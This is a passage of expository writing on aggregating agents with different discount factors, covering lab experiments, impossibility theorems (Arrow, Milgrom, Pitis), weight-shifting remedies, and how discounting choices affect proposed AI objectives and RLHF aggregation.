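Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose for others with different discount factors (*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, 2014). Sixty people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, made 38 choices each. Each time, they picked one of two sets of payoffs for a group of three, and the choice affected only what somebody else earned.

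The experiment used coloured tokens in place of real delays. Blue tokens stood for the first period, red for the second and grey for the third. For a group member with a discount factor of 0.9, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one 0.9 cents and a grey one 0.81 cents. This let the researchers control each member's patience, and it avoided the problem that people can borrow now against money they will receive later.

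In one pair of choices, the first member had a factor of 0.2 and the second had 0.9, while the third got 80 cents whatever happened:

| Option | Payoffs in cents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 105 blue tokens | 105, 105, 80 | 290 |
| 160 red tokens | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
| 105 red tokens | 21, 95, 80 | 196 |
| 160 grey tokens | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

The first choice was between blue and red, and the second was the same choice one period later. More than a third of the subjects took the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later tokens in the second, as a subject who maximises the total would. Across several such pairs of choices, 75% of subjects were present-biased and one of the 60 was time-consistent. The rest showed the opposite bias or no single pattern.

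Just under a third of the subjects chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also disliked unequal payoffs to varying degrees. This matters in the second choice above, where the larger total comes with the more unequal split.

These results are good evidence about how people add up payoffs, but weaker evidence about how they treat time. Subjects mostly saw payoffs in cents, with the discounting already done, so they had little reason to notice that one choice was a delayed copy of another. Control sessions that showed the tokens and discount factors produced choices statistically indistinguishable from those in the other sessions. Even in the control sessions, nobody had to wait for a payoff, and nobody reversed an earlier decision.

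### Arrow's last theorem

Kenneth Arrow, known for his impossibility theorem about collective choice, said in the last week of his life that his last theorem would be another impossibility theorem, about environmental policy. Milgrom (2024), in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*, completed it from Arrow's description. Several people, or family dynasties, share an environment that moves between states, as in an MDP. A policy chooses an action, possibly at random, based on the state but not the date. Arrow required only that the policy be efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else, whatever the starting state.

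The theorem assumes that everyone's discount factor is different and that every state can follow every other, whichever action the group takes. Any efficient policy is then one person's favourite in every state. For two people with Alice's and Bob's factors, the proof goes like this:

1. If a policy is efficient from some starting state, it maximises a weighted sum of the two people's discounted utilities. This is a geometric fact similar to the one behind Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose both weights are positive.
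2. From next year's point of view, the same sum gives each person their old weight times their discount factor. If we divide both by Alice's factor, her weight stays the same and Bob's halves. The policy must maximise this new sum as well, since otherwise the pair could do better by changing their plan from next year on.
3. The starting state can come up again next year, and the policy does the same thing there as before. So one policy has to be best from that state under both the old weights and the new ones.
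4. Repeating the argument halves Bob's weight again and again. In the limit only Alice's weight is left, so the policy must be her favourite.

If only Bob starts with a positive weight, the policy is his favourite. With more people, the dictator is the most patient person with a positive weight.

Step 2 needs a stricter test of efficiency than Milgrom's definition, which compares a policy only with others that ignore the date. Suppose Alice and Bob improve the hotel each year with probability 1/4. Alice then scores 10 and Bob 3.67, and no other rule that ignores the date raises one score without lowering the other. But if they wait exactly one year, Alice scores 10.33 and Bob still scores 3.67. The random compromise is therefore inefficient only when compared with plans that depend on the date.

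The assumption that every state can follow every other prevents the policy from depending on the date. If the state included the year, 2030 could never follow 2031, and an efficient policy could favour impatient people early on and patient people later. Milgrom says that the assumption enforces a view Arrow championed, that the date should be irrelevant to environmental policy. The assumption also excludes irreversible changes, such as the loss of a species, which is a weakness in a theorem about the environment.

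Milgrom's dictator has less power than the one in Arrow's first theorem. Arrow's dictator is the same person whatever anyone's preferences are, but Milgrom's may be a different person if preferences change. Milgrom therefore prefers to interpret the result as showing that, under its assumptions, no policy can be an efficient compromise between people with different time preferences.

### Letting the plan depend on the date

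Bahmani and colleagues accept that the best plan uses a calendar, and show how to compute it. Their algorithm begins with the favourite plan of the most patient person, using the next most patient to break ties. For the hotel, this means improving it at once, for a total of 13. The algorithm then works out what each owner would gain or lose by departing from this plan in a given year. Waiting costs Alice 2/3 and gains Bob 5/3 in the first year, and both amounts shrink with the owners' own factors:

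| Waiting in year | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 | +1.67 | +1 |
| 1 | −0.44 | +0.56 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.30 | +0.19 | −0.11 |

Bob's gain from waiting shrinks faster than Alice's loss, so once waiting reduces the total, it does so in every later year. The owners should wait in years 0 and 1 and then follow Alice's plan, which gives 13 + 1 + 0.11 = 14.11. In larger problems with many states and chance, the algorithm finds a date after which no departure can help and works backwards from there. The resulting plan needs no randomness and no memory except a count of the years.

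As long as the discount factors aren't too close together, the algorithm's running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, one of Bahmani and colleagues' examples requires planning 762 steps ahead. With 0.50251 and 0.50249, a similar example requires planning 120,324 steps ahead. They also tested the algorithm on randomly generated problems, using an ordinary desktop computer. With two people and 30 states, it took about 0.3 seconds when one factor was 1.32 times the other, and about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other.

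Among rules that ignore the date, the best one without randomness is never to improve the hotel, which scores 13.5. Improving it each year with a probability of 1/4 scores 13.67, and the best probability, about 0.19, adds only another 0.01. Bahmani and colleagues show that finding the best rule that ignores the date is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard even with two people who always receive the same rewards.

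Bahmani and colleagues' proof uses people with discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4 and an action that lowers each person's utility by 1 at once and raises it by 1 in every later period. Seen from the start, taking the action after two steps slightly lowers the joint total, but taking it after three raises it. A rule that ignores the date must treat early and late arrivals at the same state alike, so to get the highest total it must send them to different states. The proof arranges the routes so that a rule can separate all the arrivals this way only if a certain logic puzzle has a solution, and puzzles of this type are known to be NP-hard.

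A plan that depends on the date is easier to compute than to keep. In year 2, Bob will point out that equal weights would let him wait longer. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply to Jackson and Yariv by distinguishing two requirements. One is that people still want to follow their plan when its later steps fall due. The other is that they weigh each other's future utility in the same way whenever they consider it. A group with different discount factors can't meet both unless it follows one person, but it can meet the first by multiplying each person's starting weight by their own γ once for every year that has passed. In year 2, this gives Alice 80% of the weight and Bob 20%.

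Millner and Heal show that taking away most of Bob's influence, which may look unfair, is equivalent to keeping equal weights on the owners' whole lives, counted from the start. By the end of the two-year wait, Bob has already had 4 of the 4.22 he was due under the plan, while Alice has had only 5 of her 9.89. If Bob agreed to the plan because it favoured him early on, he has little ground for reopening it when Alice's turn comes. This argument works best when the same people are there throughout. Millner and Heal think that weighing everyone afresh is more plausible when a later generation takes over the decision.

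Hayashi and Lombardi are less comfortable with shifting weights. In their example, a patient person shares resources with someone who cares only about today. Any plan that respects the Pareto condition gives the second person nothing from the second day on, and they doubt that a planner could bring themselves to carry it out. In less extreme cases, the less patient person's share shrinks toward zero more slowly. If Alice and Bob divide a fixed income and each has logarithmic utility, Alice's share under equal starting weights is a half in the first year, two thirds in the second and 99.9% after ten years. With factors of 0.96 and 0.95 instead, the more patient owner would get nearly three times as much as the other after a century and about 190 times as much after five. Pakhnin reports that, in general, every efficient plan in the standard model of saving with separate consumption eventually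 leaves all but the most patient person with nothing.

### Requiring less agreement

The other main approach keeps a single constant γ and weakens the Pareto condition. Hayashi and Lombardi's version, consensus Pareto, requires the planner to follow the group only if one plan gives each person a higher discounted sum of utility under every member's discount factor. They argue that people's patience depends partly on their upbringing and income, so society need not endorse an agreement that exists only because some members discount heavily.

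Under consensus Pareto, the planner can add up everyone's yearly utilities with Harsanyi-style weights, but γ must still be one member's factor. If the planner also treats people alike and γ never jumps when someone's factor changes slightly, the planner must choose γ by a rule such as taking the lowest, middle or highest factor in the group. Adding up utilities helps when people want different things, because Bob's tastes can count even if the planner uses Alice's factor. It doesn't help with the hotel, because the owners' yearly utilities are identical and the planner must still choose between Alice's factor, which means improving the hotel at once, and Bob's, which means never improving it.

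Consensus Pareto also lets the planner ignore some agreements that seem reasonable. Suppose Alice lends Bob 1 unit now and he repays 2 next year. Bob gains 1 − 2 × 1/3 = 1/3, and Alice gains 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. A planner who weights them equally and uses one γ for both finds no benefit, because one person's gain equals the other's loss in each year.

*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) weakens the condition so that the planner must follow a preference only if every person in every generation shares it. In the model, each person lives for one period but also cares about later periods, and a child inherits the parent's tastes and patience. Suppose the hotel passes to Alice's and Bob's children after a year. For the children, the builder's contract begins with a loss of $72,000, followed by an equal gain a year later. Both children discount the gain, so both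 object, and a planner with γ = 1/2 is free to refuse the contract.

Counting later generations tends to make the planner more patient. Bob gives next year's utility a weight of 1/3, but his child, who lives in that year, gives it a weight of 1. If the planner adds the child's preferences to Bob's with a weight of 4/15, next year's utility counts as 1/3 + 4/15 = 0.6. The planner can reach any γ above Bob's factor by giving Bob's descendants positive weights, but a γ below it would require negative weights for some of them.

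The lowest acceptable γ depends on whether everyone has the same yearly utility. If they do, and the number of generations is finite, Feng and Ke find that any γ above the least patient person's discount factor is acceptable, which for the hotel means any γ above 1/3. If people's yearly utilities differ enough that no one's is a combination of the others', valid weights must exist for each family separately, so the planner has to be more patient than the most patient person. A large and varied society is likely to include someone very patient, so Feng and Ke take this as support for a pure time preference close to zero.

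However, a planner this patient may overrule everyone alive. At γ = 0.8, the planner takes $1,000 from each of today's owners to give their children $1,400, although both owners object. This is defensible if the children are separate people with claims of their own. It is much less convincing if next year's owners are Alice and Bob themselves, because then we are treating each of them as a series of different people and weighing the interests of the later ones against the choices of the present one.

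### One factor for both

The owners could also agree on a common γ. They would then improve the hotel at once if γ is above 4/7, and never if it is below. Measured by their own discount factors, improving at once gives a total of 13 and never improving gives 13.5, so using a common factor loses at least 0.61, or about 4% of the best total. That loss may be worth accepting for a rule that nobody has to remember or enforce. But the owners will also sometimes turn down an offer they both want, as with the builder's contract.

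A larger group might want to settle the matter by majority vote. Jackson and Yariv show why voting directly on plans can fail. Suppose three owners with factors of 0, 1/2 and 1 compare their current plan with two changes to everyone's income over the next three years:

| Plan | Change in income | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | +1, −6, +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
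| R | +2, −6, +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

Q beats the current plan by two votes to one, R beats Q, and the current plan beats R, so whichever plan they adopt, a majority would prefer another.

Voting on the factor itself avoids such a cycle if each owner prefers a common γ closer to their own factor, because the middle factor then beats every alternative. The middle factor here is 1/2, so the owners would keep their current plan, even though two of the three prefer Q.

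## An agent that puts off work

Alice and Bob put off improving their hotel because they discount the future differently. A single agent can fall into the same pattern if it has two aims with different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day's play earns 0.5 and a day's work earns 0.3. The discount factor γ is 0.5 for play, which matters mostly on the day itself, and 0.9 for work. The agent adds up the two discounted totals with equal weights:

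| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. Play beats work today by 0.5 to 0.3, but tomorrow's work is worth 0.27 today and tomorrow's play only 0.25. When tomorrow comes, the agent starts counting from that day, and play again beats work by 0.5 to 0.3. So the agent puts off work every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

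Nothing changes from one day to the next, so this problem is an MDP with only one state. An agent whose choice depends only on the state must follow the same rule every day, and the best such rule is to always work, which gives 3.00. To get 3.20, the agent has to remember whether it has already played. But every MDP of this kind has an optimal policy that ignores the past, so no reward that depends only on the current state and action can make "play once, then work" the single best plan.

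### The impossibility result

Pitis proves that the problem is general. He considers preferences over ways of acting from a given state onwards, and sets four conditions:

- Expected utility: the preferences that express each aim, and those of the agent, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Time consistency: once the agent has settled on today's action, it ranks the ways of continuing in the same order today as it will tomorrow.
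- Pareto indifference: Harsanyi's condition, applied to aims instead of people.
- Technical conditions: the method works for any aims that meet the first two conditions, and each aim can make a difference to the agent's ranking.

The aims can also belong to different people. Pitis requires only Pareto indifference because one of them might be a sociopath. Under this condition, the agent is allowed to do the opposite of what the sociopath wants if everyone else is indifferent.

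The first two conditions imply that the value of a plan is today's reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. The first and third imply, by Harsanyi's theorem, that the agent's value is a weighted sum of the aims' values. We find a contradiction when we calculate the same thing in two ways. Suppose the agent has chosen today's action and is comparing two continuations. Measured tomorrow, the first is better by p for play and by q for work.

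1. If we discount each aim separately and then add, the first continuation is better today by 0.5 × w_play × p + 0.9 × w_work × q.
2. If we add first and then apply the agent's own discount factor γ, it is better by γ × (w_play × p + w_work × q).
3. The two results must be equal for every pair of continuations. For a pair that differs only in play, q is 0, so γ must be 0.5. For a pair that differs only in work, p is 0, so γ must be 0.9.

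Pitis finds such pairs by letting the agent choose at random. Suppose three continuations rank in one order for play and in the reverse order for work. Some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle continuation for play, but a different lottery between them is generally needed to match it for work.

The four conditions are therefore compatible only if every aim has the same discount factor. Letting γ vary with the state and action doesn't help, because the argument applies to each state and action separately. Economists had already proved similar results for streams of consumption, but Pitis's version applies directly to the way researchers build learning agents. He points out that some researchers have merged MDPs for different tasks by assuming equal discount factors, without justifying the assumption. He also extends the result to agents that choose randomly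 but favour better options, as language models do, though his reasons for doing so are practical.

### Carrying the weights forward

The calculation uses the same weights today and tomorrow, because the agent's ranking depends only on its present state and not on how it got there. Pitis gives up this assumption. If tomorrow's weights can be different, the two results agree as long as

γ × (tomorrow's weight) = (the aim's own discount factor) × (today's weight)

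for each aim. Apart from a common scale, each aim's weight is therefore multiplied by its own discount factor after every step. If both weights start at 1, they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work on the second day. A day's play then counts as 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day's work as 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, as it had planned. Millner and Heal's rule for groups shifts people's weights in the same way.

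The agent stores the current weights as part of its state, so its reward again depends only on the state and action. This takes only one number for each aim. Storing the whole past would quickly become impractical, since twenty days of choosing between two actions produce over a million possible histories. If the discount factors are constant, the agent could store a count of the days instead, but the weights also work when the factors depend on what the agent does.

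The rule determines only the ratio between the weights, so the agent's own γ remains open. Pitis suggests several ways to choose it. One is to use the highest factor, 0.9, which keeps work's weight at 1 and lowers play's to 0.56 after a day. Another is to make the weights add up to 1 at every step, so that γ is 0.7 on the first day, 0.76 on the second, and approaches 0.9 over time. Both give the same plan because they keep the ratio between the weights the same. But the choice matters for comparing how well things go at different dates. Pitis calls it a normative question and leaves it unanswered, warning researchers not to accept a solution just because it seems to work.

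He also asks whether there is an "objective" time preference that we should apply to every aim, which would remove the impossibility.

### Should the first day decide?

After ten steps, play's weight relative to work's is (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.003. A day's play would have to be worth more than 107 to outweigh a day's work worth 0.3. The agent therefore follows its first day's preferences on every later day, and those preferences give distant play almost no weight. Pitis cites the economists John Ferejohn and Talbot Page, who showed in 1978 that stationarity and some mild conditions make the first period a dictator, and he adds that this is, in a sense, what time consistency means.

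There is a good case for binding the later selves. If each day's self is free to choose, the agent always plays, which is worth 1.00 to each self. If the first day's plan binds them, each later self gets 3.00 by its own valuation. Each would prefer the 3.20 it would get by playing once and leaving the work to its successors, but they can't all do that. Compared with always working, the plan raises the first self's value from 3.00 to 3.20 and leaves no later self worse off. A method that gives every day equal importance and picks one rule for all of them would miss this improvement, and so violate the Pareto condition.

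This argument assumes the later selves share the first self's preferences. Pitis thinks preferences change, and that our generation "should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors". If the days stand for generations, the first generation gets a holiday and all the others work, only because the first got to choose. Adding up the preferences of all generations with positive weights doesn't solve the problem, because in an endless future it leads to what Chichilnisky calls a dictatorship of the present.

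The case for binding oneself seems stronger for one person with stable tastes, since she would lose two thirds of her total utility without it. Later generations also gain from a commitment that stops everyone putting off work. But they have no reason to accept the first generation's commitment over others that would serve them just as well, especially once they want different things.

### Historical discounting

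Pitis proposes two compromises. In the simpler one, the first self binds the agent for a fixed number of days, and then the weights return to their starting values. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, the first self already has a total of about 3.09, whatever happens afterwards, so it loses little by giving up control of the distant future. However, the agent takes another day off each time the weights reset.

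The other compromise, historical discounting, mixes the stored weights with fresh ones after every step:

new weight = η × (old weight × the aim's discount factor ÷ γ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight

Here η, which is unrelated to the η in the Ramsey rule, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the past counts. The first day determines everything when η is 1, and the past has no effect when η is 0.

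Suppose γ is 0.9 and the fresh weights are always 1. Work's weight stays at 1, and the agent plays whenever play's weight is above 0.6. At η = 0.95, play's weight falls to 0.58 after one day and keeps falling, so the agent plays once and then works. At η = 0.5, play's weight never falls below 0.69, so the agent plays forever. Any η above 0.9 gives the best plan, and between 0.6 and 0.9 the agent plays for a few days before it starts working. At 0.6 or below, it never starts, so historical discounting prevents endless procrastination only if the agent gives the past a lot of weight.

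It also depends on the γ that Pitis leaves open. If γ were fixed at 0.7 and η at 0.95, work's stored weight would grow by more than a fifth every day. The fresh weights would soon be too small to matter, and everything would again depend on the first day.

Pitis tests the method on an agent whose preferences change. Over the first ten days, it gradually stops valuing everyday play and comes to value occasional play, which earns 0.5 only if the agent hasn't played in the previous nine days. Occasional play has a discount factor of 0.9, the same as work. Some of his results are:

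| η | What the agent does | Total by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then once every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then once every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.95 | Plays for 1 day, works for 23, then plays once every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 1 | Plays for 1 day, then always works | 3.200 |

At η = 0.95, the first self gives up only about 1% of its best total, and the agent eventually acts on its new preferences. But it keeps working for two weeks after the change is complete. The totals measure only what the first self loses, so we can't use them to judge whether the delay is fair to the later selves. A lower η would shorten the delay, but the agent would also spend more days playing at the start.

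### Weights that follow beliefs

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a different reason for weights to change over time. It considers a machine that acts on behalf of two principals (people, companies or states) who disagree about how the world works.

In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from half a cake. But a robot that gives them fixed, equal weights always cuts the cake in half, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Critch shows that with any fixed weights, at least one of them expects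 less than 27.

The robot can carry out the deal by multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot observes. When the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and cutting it in half scores 18 + 2 = 20.

Critch proves that a policy can be efficient only if it follows this rule for some pair of starting weights. His proof treats the weights as probabilities in an imaginary lottery, which decides both whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. A machine that maximises expected utility in this lottery updates these probabilities as it would any others, according to how well each person's beliefs predicted the evidence. If both people have the same beliefs, the ratio between their weights never changes, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

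Critch compares the robot to a device for settling bets. Alice gets more cake because both of them agreed to a bet that each expected to win, not because good predictors deserve more. They can't both be right. Whatever the true chance of red, their expected utilities under the bet add up to 30, compared with 40 if they share the cake. Pitis makes a related criticism of a later version by Nishant Desai, Critch and Stuart Russell. If the machine knows more than its principals, the bargain gives a worse result for society than the machine could otherwise achieve, so he thinks we should first try to bring the principals' beliefs together.

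Critch assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He accepts that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, because she should then want to learn from him. People might also lie about their beliefs to gain influence. Like Harsanyi's theorem, Critch's result doesn't determine the starting weights.

With constant discount factors, Pitis's weights shift on a predictable schedule, always towards the most patient aim, whereas Critch's weights depend on what happens. The two rules can be combined, because Critch allows any utility function over whole histories, including discounted sums. For example, if Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, Bob keeps his share of influence only if he assigns each day's observation 1.8 times the probability Alice does.

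Bob may come to regret either arrangement. If Alice gives each of three observations in a row a probability of 90% and Bob gives each 10%, her weight becomes 729 times his, even without discounting. He agreed to this when he expected to be right, but after the observations he may have changed his mind about the world and want to start again with equal weights.

### Learning with other discount functions

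A constant γ is only one way to discount. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) describes it as the combination of two properties. First, the discount depends only on the delay, not on today's date. Second, discounts multiply, so the discount from Monday to Wednesday equals the discount from Monday to Tuesday times the discount from Tuesday to Wednesday. Under mild conditions, only a constant γ has both properties.

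When Pitis's agent starts counting afresh each day, it has the first property but not the second, because its joint discount factor rises with the delay, as the hotel owners' did. Carrying the weights forward restores the second property but gives up the first. The Bellman equation then works again, but the agent has to know the date or store the weights.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) uses the same kind of weights for an agent that has a single aim and discounts hyperbolically. The paper approximates the hyperbolic curve by a weighted sum of ordinary discount factors, and after t steps it multiplies the weight on each factor by that factor to the power of t. An earlier method, by William Fedus and colleagues, kept the weights fixed, so the agent discounted at every step as if it were the first.

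Moghimi and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 Atari video games. The changing weights did better in 39 of them, with a median improvement of 18%. They still did considerably better than an agent that also knew the time but used the inconsistent objective, so the benefit doesn't come only from knowing the time. The researchers ran each game only three times, with a fifth of the usual training, and don't claim to have the best Atari agent. The results suggest that restarting the count makes learning worse in practice. They don't show whether later selves should be bound by the preferences of the first step, because the method simply adopts those preferences.

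Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, instead let every self decide. They treat the successive selves as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, a policy that no self can improve on by changing only its own action. If the selves in Pitis's example don't remember the past, the only equilibrium is to always play, because playing today earns more than working, whatever the later selves do. An equilibrium can therefore be the worst plan available. Selves who remember the past can do better. If each expects a single day's play to lead to play for ever, working is worth 3.00 and playing only 1.00, so they all work.

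Equilibria can also be hard to compute. In one of Cao and Wang's examples, an agent loses 2 units of utility in every period until it leaves a bad state, and leaving for certain loses it an extra 4. It discounts by the average of two curves, with factors of 0.99 and 0.01. Their algorithm starts with a guess about what later selves will do, finds the best response, and uses that response as the next guess. The best response is to stay if later selves leave at once, because waiting then loses only about 3 after discounting, and to leave if they nearly always stay, because waiting then loses about 50. The algorithm switches between these two answers for ever, although there is an equilibrium in which each self leaves with a probability of a little under one half. In a different example, with factors of 0.85 and 0.10, the algorithm converges quickly.

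Learning an equilibrium from experience can also be less reliable than ordinary learning. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) reports that, in an investment problem, what the agent learned varied much more when its preferences were time-inconsistent.

Ko and Huh's method chooses actions without using the Bellman equation. At each decision, it simulates many possible futures, discounts them all from that moment, measures how a small change in the present state would affect the total, and uses that to choose the action. In an investment problem with hyperbolic discounting, its average error in how much to consume was about 0.003, compared with 0.064 for the best of the other methods and 0.47 for PPO, a standard learning algorithm. PPO had a harder task because it learns without a model of the environment. Ko and Huh's method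 needs a simulator, or a learned model, that lets it calculate the effect of such small changes.

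## Proposals to make the sum an AI system's objective

Some people want to give an AI system the double sum itself as its goal. The plainest proposal is Time × Scope, which Beyond Singularity (2025), in *Beyond Short-Termism*, put forward on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Beyond Singularity is a pen name, and the post is a sketch for discussion, not a working system. Its objective is

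U = Σ γ^t w_i v_i(t)

Here v_i(t) is how well person or group i fares at time t, measured by things such as suffering, freedom and satisfied preferences. The author worries that people are short-sighted and care mostly about those close to them, and that an AI system trained on their behaviour would be the same. Setting γ and the weights openly is meant to correct this.

The post's example is a hydroelectric dam. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 0.2 on distant others, the system advises building it. With γ = 1.02 and weights of 1.4 on future people and 1.3 on animals, it advises against building it. The post gives no utilities, so readers can't check either recommendation. In a made-up example to show what drives them, local people have a weight of 1 and gain 10 a year for 50 years, while everyone else loses 6 a year for 200 years.

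| γ per year | Weight on others | Locals' gain | Others' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 89.5 | 10.8 | +78.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 89.5 | 75.6 | +13.9 |
| 1.02 | 0.2 | 863 | 3,151 | −2,288 |
| 1.02 | 1.4 | 863 | 22,056 | −21,193 |

The first and last rows are the post's two settings, and they give opposite verdicts, as the author says. Swapping the weights changes neither verdict, so the difference comes from the discount factor. The weights affect the verdict only when γ is between about 0.964 and 1.008. At γ = 1, for example, the locals' gain of 500 outweighs a loss of 240 at the low weight but not a loss of 1,680 at the high one.

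### Discount factors above 1

At γ = 1.02, the weight on utility doubles every 35 years. A headache in 100 years counts 7.2 times as much as one today, and 10.1 times as much if the future person also has a weight of 1.4. The headache argument against discounting applies here too, since it is just as hard to see why a headache should matter more because it happens later.

A discount factor above 1 also gives an AI system a reason to delay benefits forever. Suppose the factor is 1.02 per year and a cake never spoils. Serving the cake next year is then always worth 2% more than serving it now, so the system never serves it.

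The far future also dominates the sum. With a constant yearly loss, years 201 to 250 count 1.7 times as much as the first 200 years combined. Suppose the reservoir silts up after 200 years and becomes a wetland that gives others 4 a year. The total is still −21,193 if the sum stops at year 200, but it is +4,163 if the sum stops at year 250, and the system then builds the dam. The choice of cut-off date therefore determines whether the dam is built, and some cut-off is needed because the sum is infinite for a constant stream that never ends.

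In the comments, a reader pointed out that uncertainty grows with the time horizon. Beyond Singularity replied by adding a confidence term, ρ(t), that shrinks as forecasts get vaguer, and suggesting a rule to ignore anything beyond 250 years unless ρ is above 0.15. If confidence falls by 2% a year, it almost exactly cancels the 1.02, and every year counts about the same. But better forecasts would tilt the system towards the future again. Also, an expected utility already allows for the chance that a forecast is wrong, so multiplying it by ρ would count the same uncertainty twice.

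The best defence of a factor above 1 is that it corrects biased inputs. If people undervalue each further year of delay by 2%, multiplying their valuations by 1.02 a year roughly restores equal treatment. This works when v_i(t) comes from people's present opinions about the future, but not when it measures how much someone will actually suffer at the time, because then there is no bias to correct. The choice of a factor above 1 is one of the proposal's open questions.

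Under the proposal, an assembly of experts would set ranges for γ and the weights once or twice a year, and feedback from users would adjust them continuously within fixed constitutional limits. Small adjustments to γ would have large effects, since utility in year 200 has a weight of 52 at γ = 1.02, 7.3 at 1.01 and 0.13 at 0.99.

It is also unclear what the system could learn about γ from users' feedback. Tannira and Bettencourt report that discount rates measured in laboratories are hard to determine and are poor predictors of behaviour elsewhere. They add that the risk of dying explains rates only a tenth to a hundredth as high as the rates that people and animals show. A system that learned γ from people's choices would learn the impatience that the proposal is supposed to correct.

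The author says the structure would still work with a hyperbolic curve in place of γ^t, but the system would then need something like the stored weights in Pitis's repair to stick to its plans.

### The length of a step

How much a discount factor γ discounts the future depends on how long each time step lasts. If γ = 0.99 and each step is a day, utility a year from now has a weight of about 0.03. With the same γ and steps of a year, utility a century from now has a weight of about 0.37.

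With a weight of 1.4 on others, a system with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per year rejects the dam. If the factor is 0.99 per day instead, the system builds it, because almost nothing after the first year counts and the locals' 10 is more than 6 × 1.4 = 8.4. An engineer who reuses a familiar value of γ in a system that makes decisions more often can therefore reverse the result without meaning to.

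To keep the yearly factor at 0.99 with daily steps, the daily factor γ must be about 0.99997. Cutting the error bound to 1% of its starting value took 459 rounds of updates at γ = 0.99 and would take about 167,000 at this value. Engineers therefore have a strong reason to choose a lower γ to reduce computation.

An example from Rawat shows how a lower discount factor γ can change decisions. A bus engine produces 1 per period at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage. In each period, a low-mileage engine has an even chance of becoming a high-mileage one, and replacing an engine costs 0.5. The manager should replace a high-mileage engine at Rawat's γ of 0.9, but should never replace it if γ is below about 0.61. If the same numbers described a flood barrier, an engineer who lowered γ below 0.61 to speed up training would have decided to let the barrier decay.

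Designers can separate the ethical and computational roles of γ. They can choose a γ they are willing to defend, train with a lower one if they have to, and then score the resulting plans with the original γ. This won't find the best plan, but it will show how much worse the lower γ makes the plans, and for whom.

### Whose utility goes into the sum

The dam example assumes that somebody has already decided whom to count. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides this problem into three questions: who has standing, how to measure their views, and how to combine them. In the double sum, these correspond roughly to which people i stands for, what u_i is, and how the utilities are weighted and added. Baum mainly discusses whose ethical views an AI system should follow, but he notes that a designer who builds in a fixed theory, such as utilitarianism, also has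 to decide whom to count.

His example of standing is a self-driving car whose passengers may want to go fast, while almost everyone else would benefit if it saved energy. One study found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. If the car learns its driving style from its passengers, only they have standing.

Baum thinks leaving out children, about a quarter of the world's population, may not matter much if their parents have standing, because parents usually look after their children's interests. Future generations are at much greater risk. In the dam example with γ = 1 and equal weights, the total is 500 − 1,200 = −700. If the sum leaves out all harm after the first 50 years, the total is 500 − 300 = +200. Leaving out later people changes the verdict just as heavy discounting would, even though γ is 1.

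Some researchers hope to avoid these choices by letting the AI system work out what people want. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a highly capable system would act on the views that people would hold if they were as intelligent as it is. Baum replies that designers can't let the system decide who has standing, because its answer depends on whose views it starts with. A defender could point out that a group can choose to include others, as male voters did when they gave women the vote, although women could campaign for their inclusion and future people and animals can't.

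In current practice, designers can easily answer the third question without noticing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that pooling them this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in people's rankings. Suppose two people slightly enjoy a joke (+1 each) and it badly hurts a third (−10). Telling the joke wins two to one by rankings, even though its total utility is −8. Some complaints about adding up preferences are therefore about counting votes, and a true sum of utilities would do better.

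### Maximising human power

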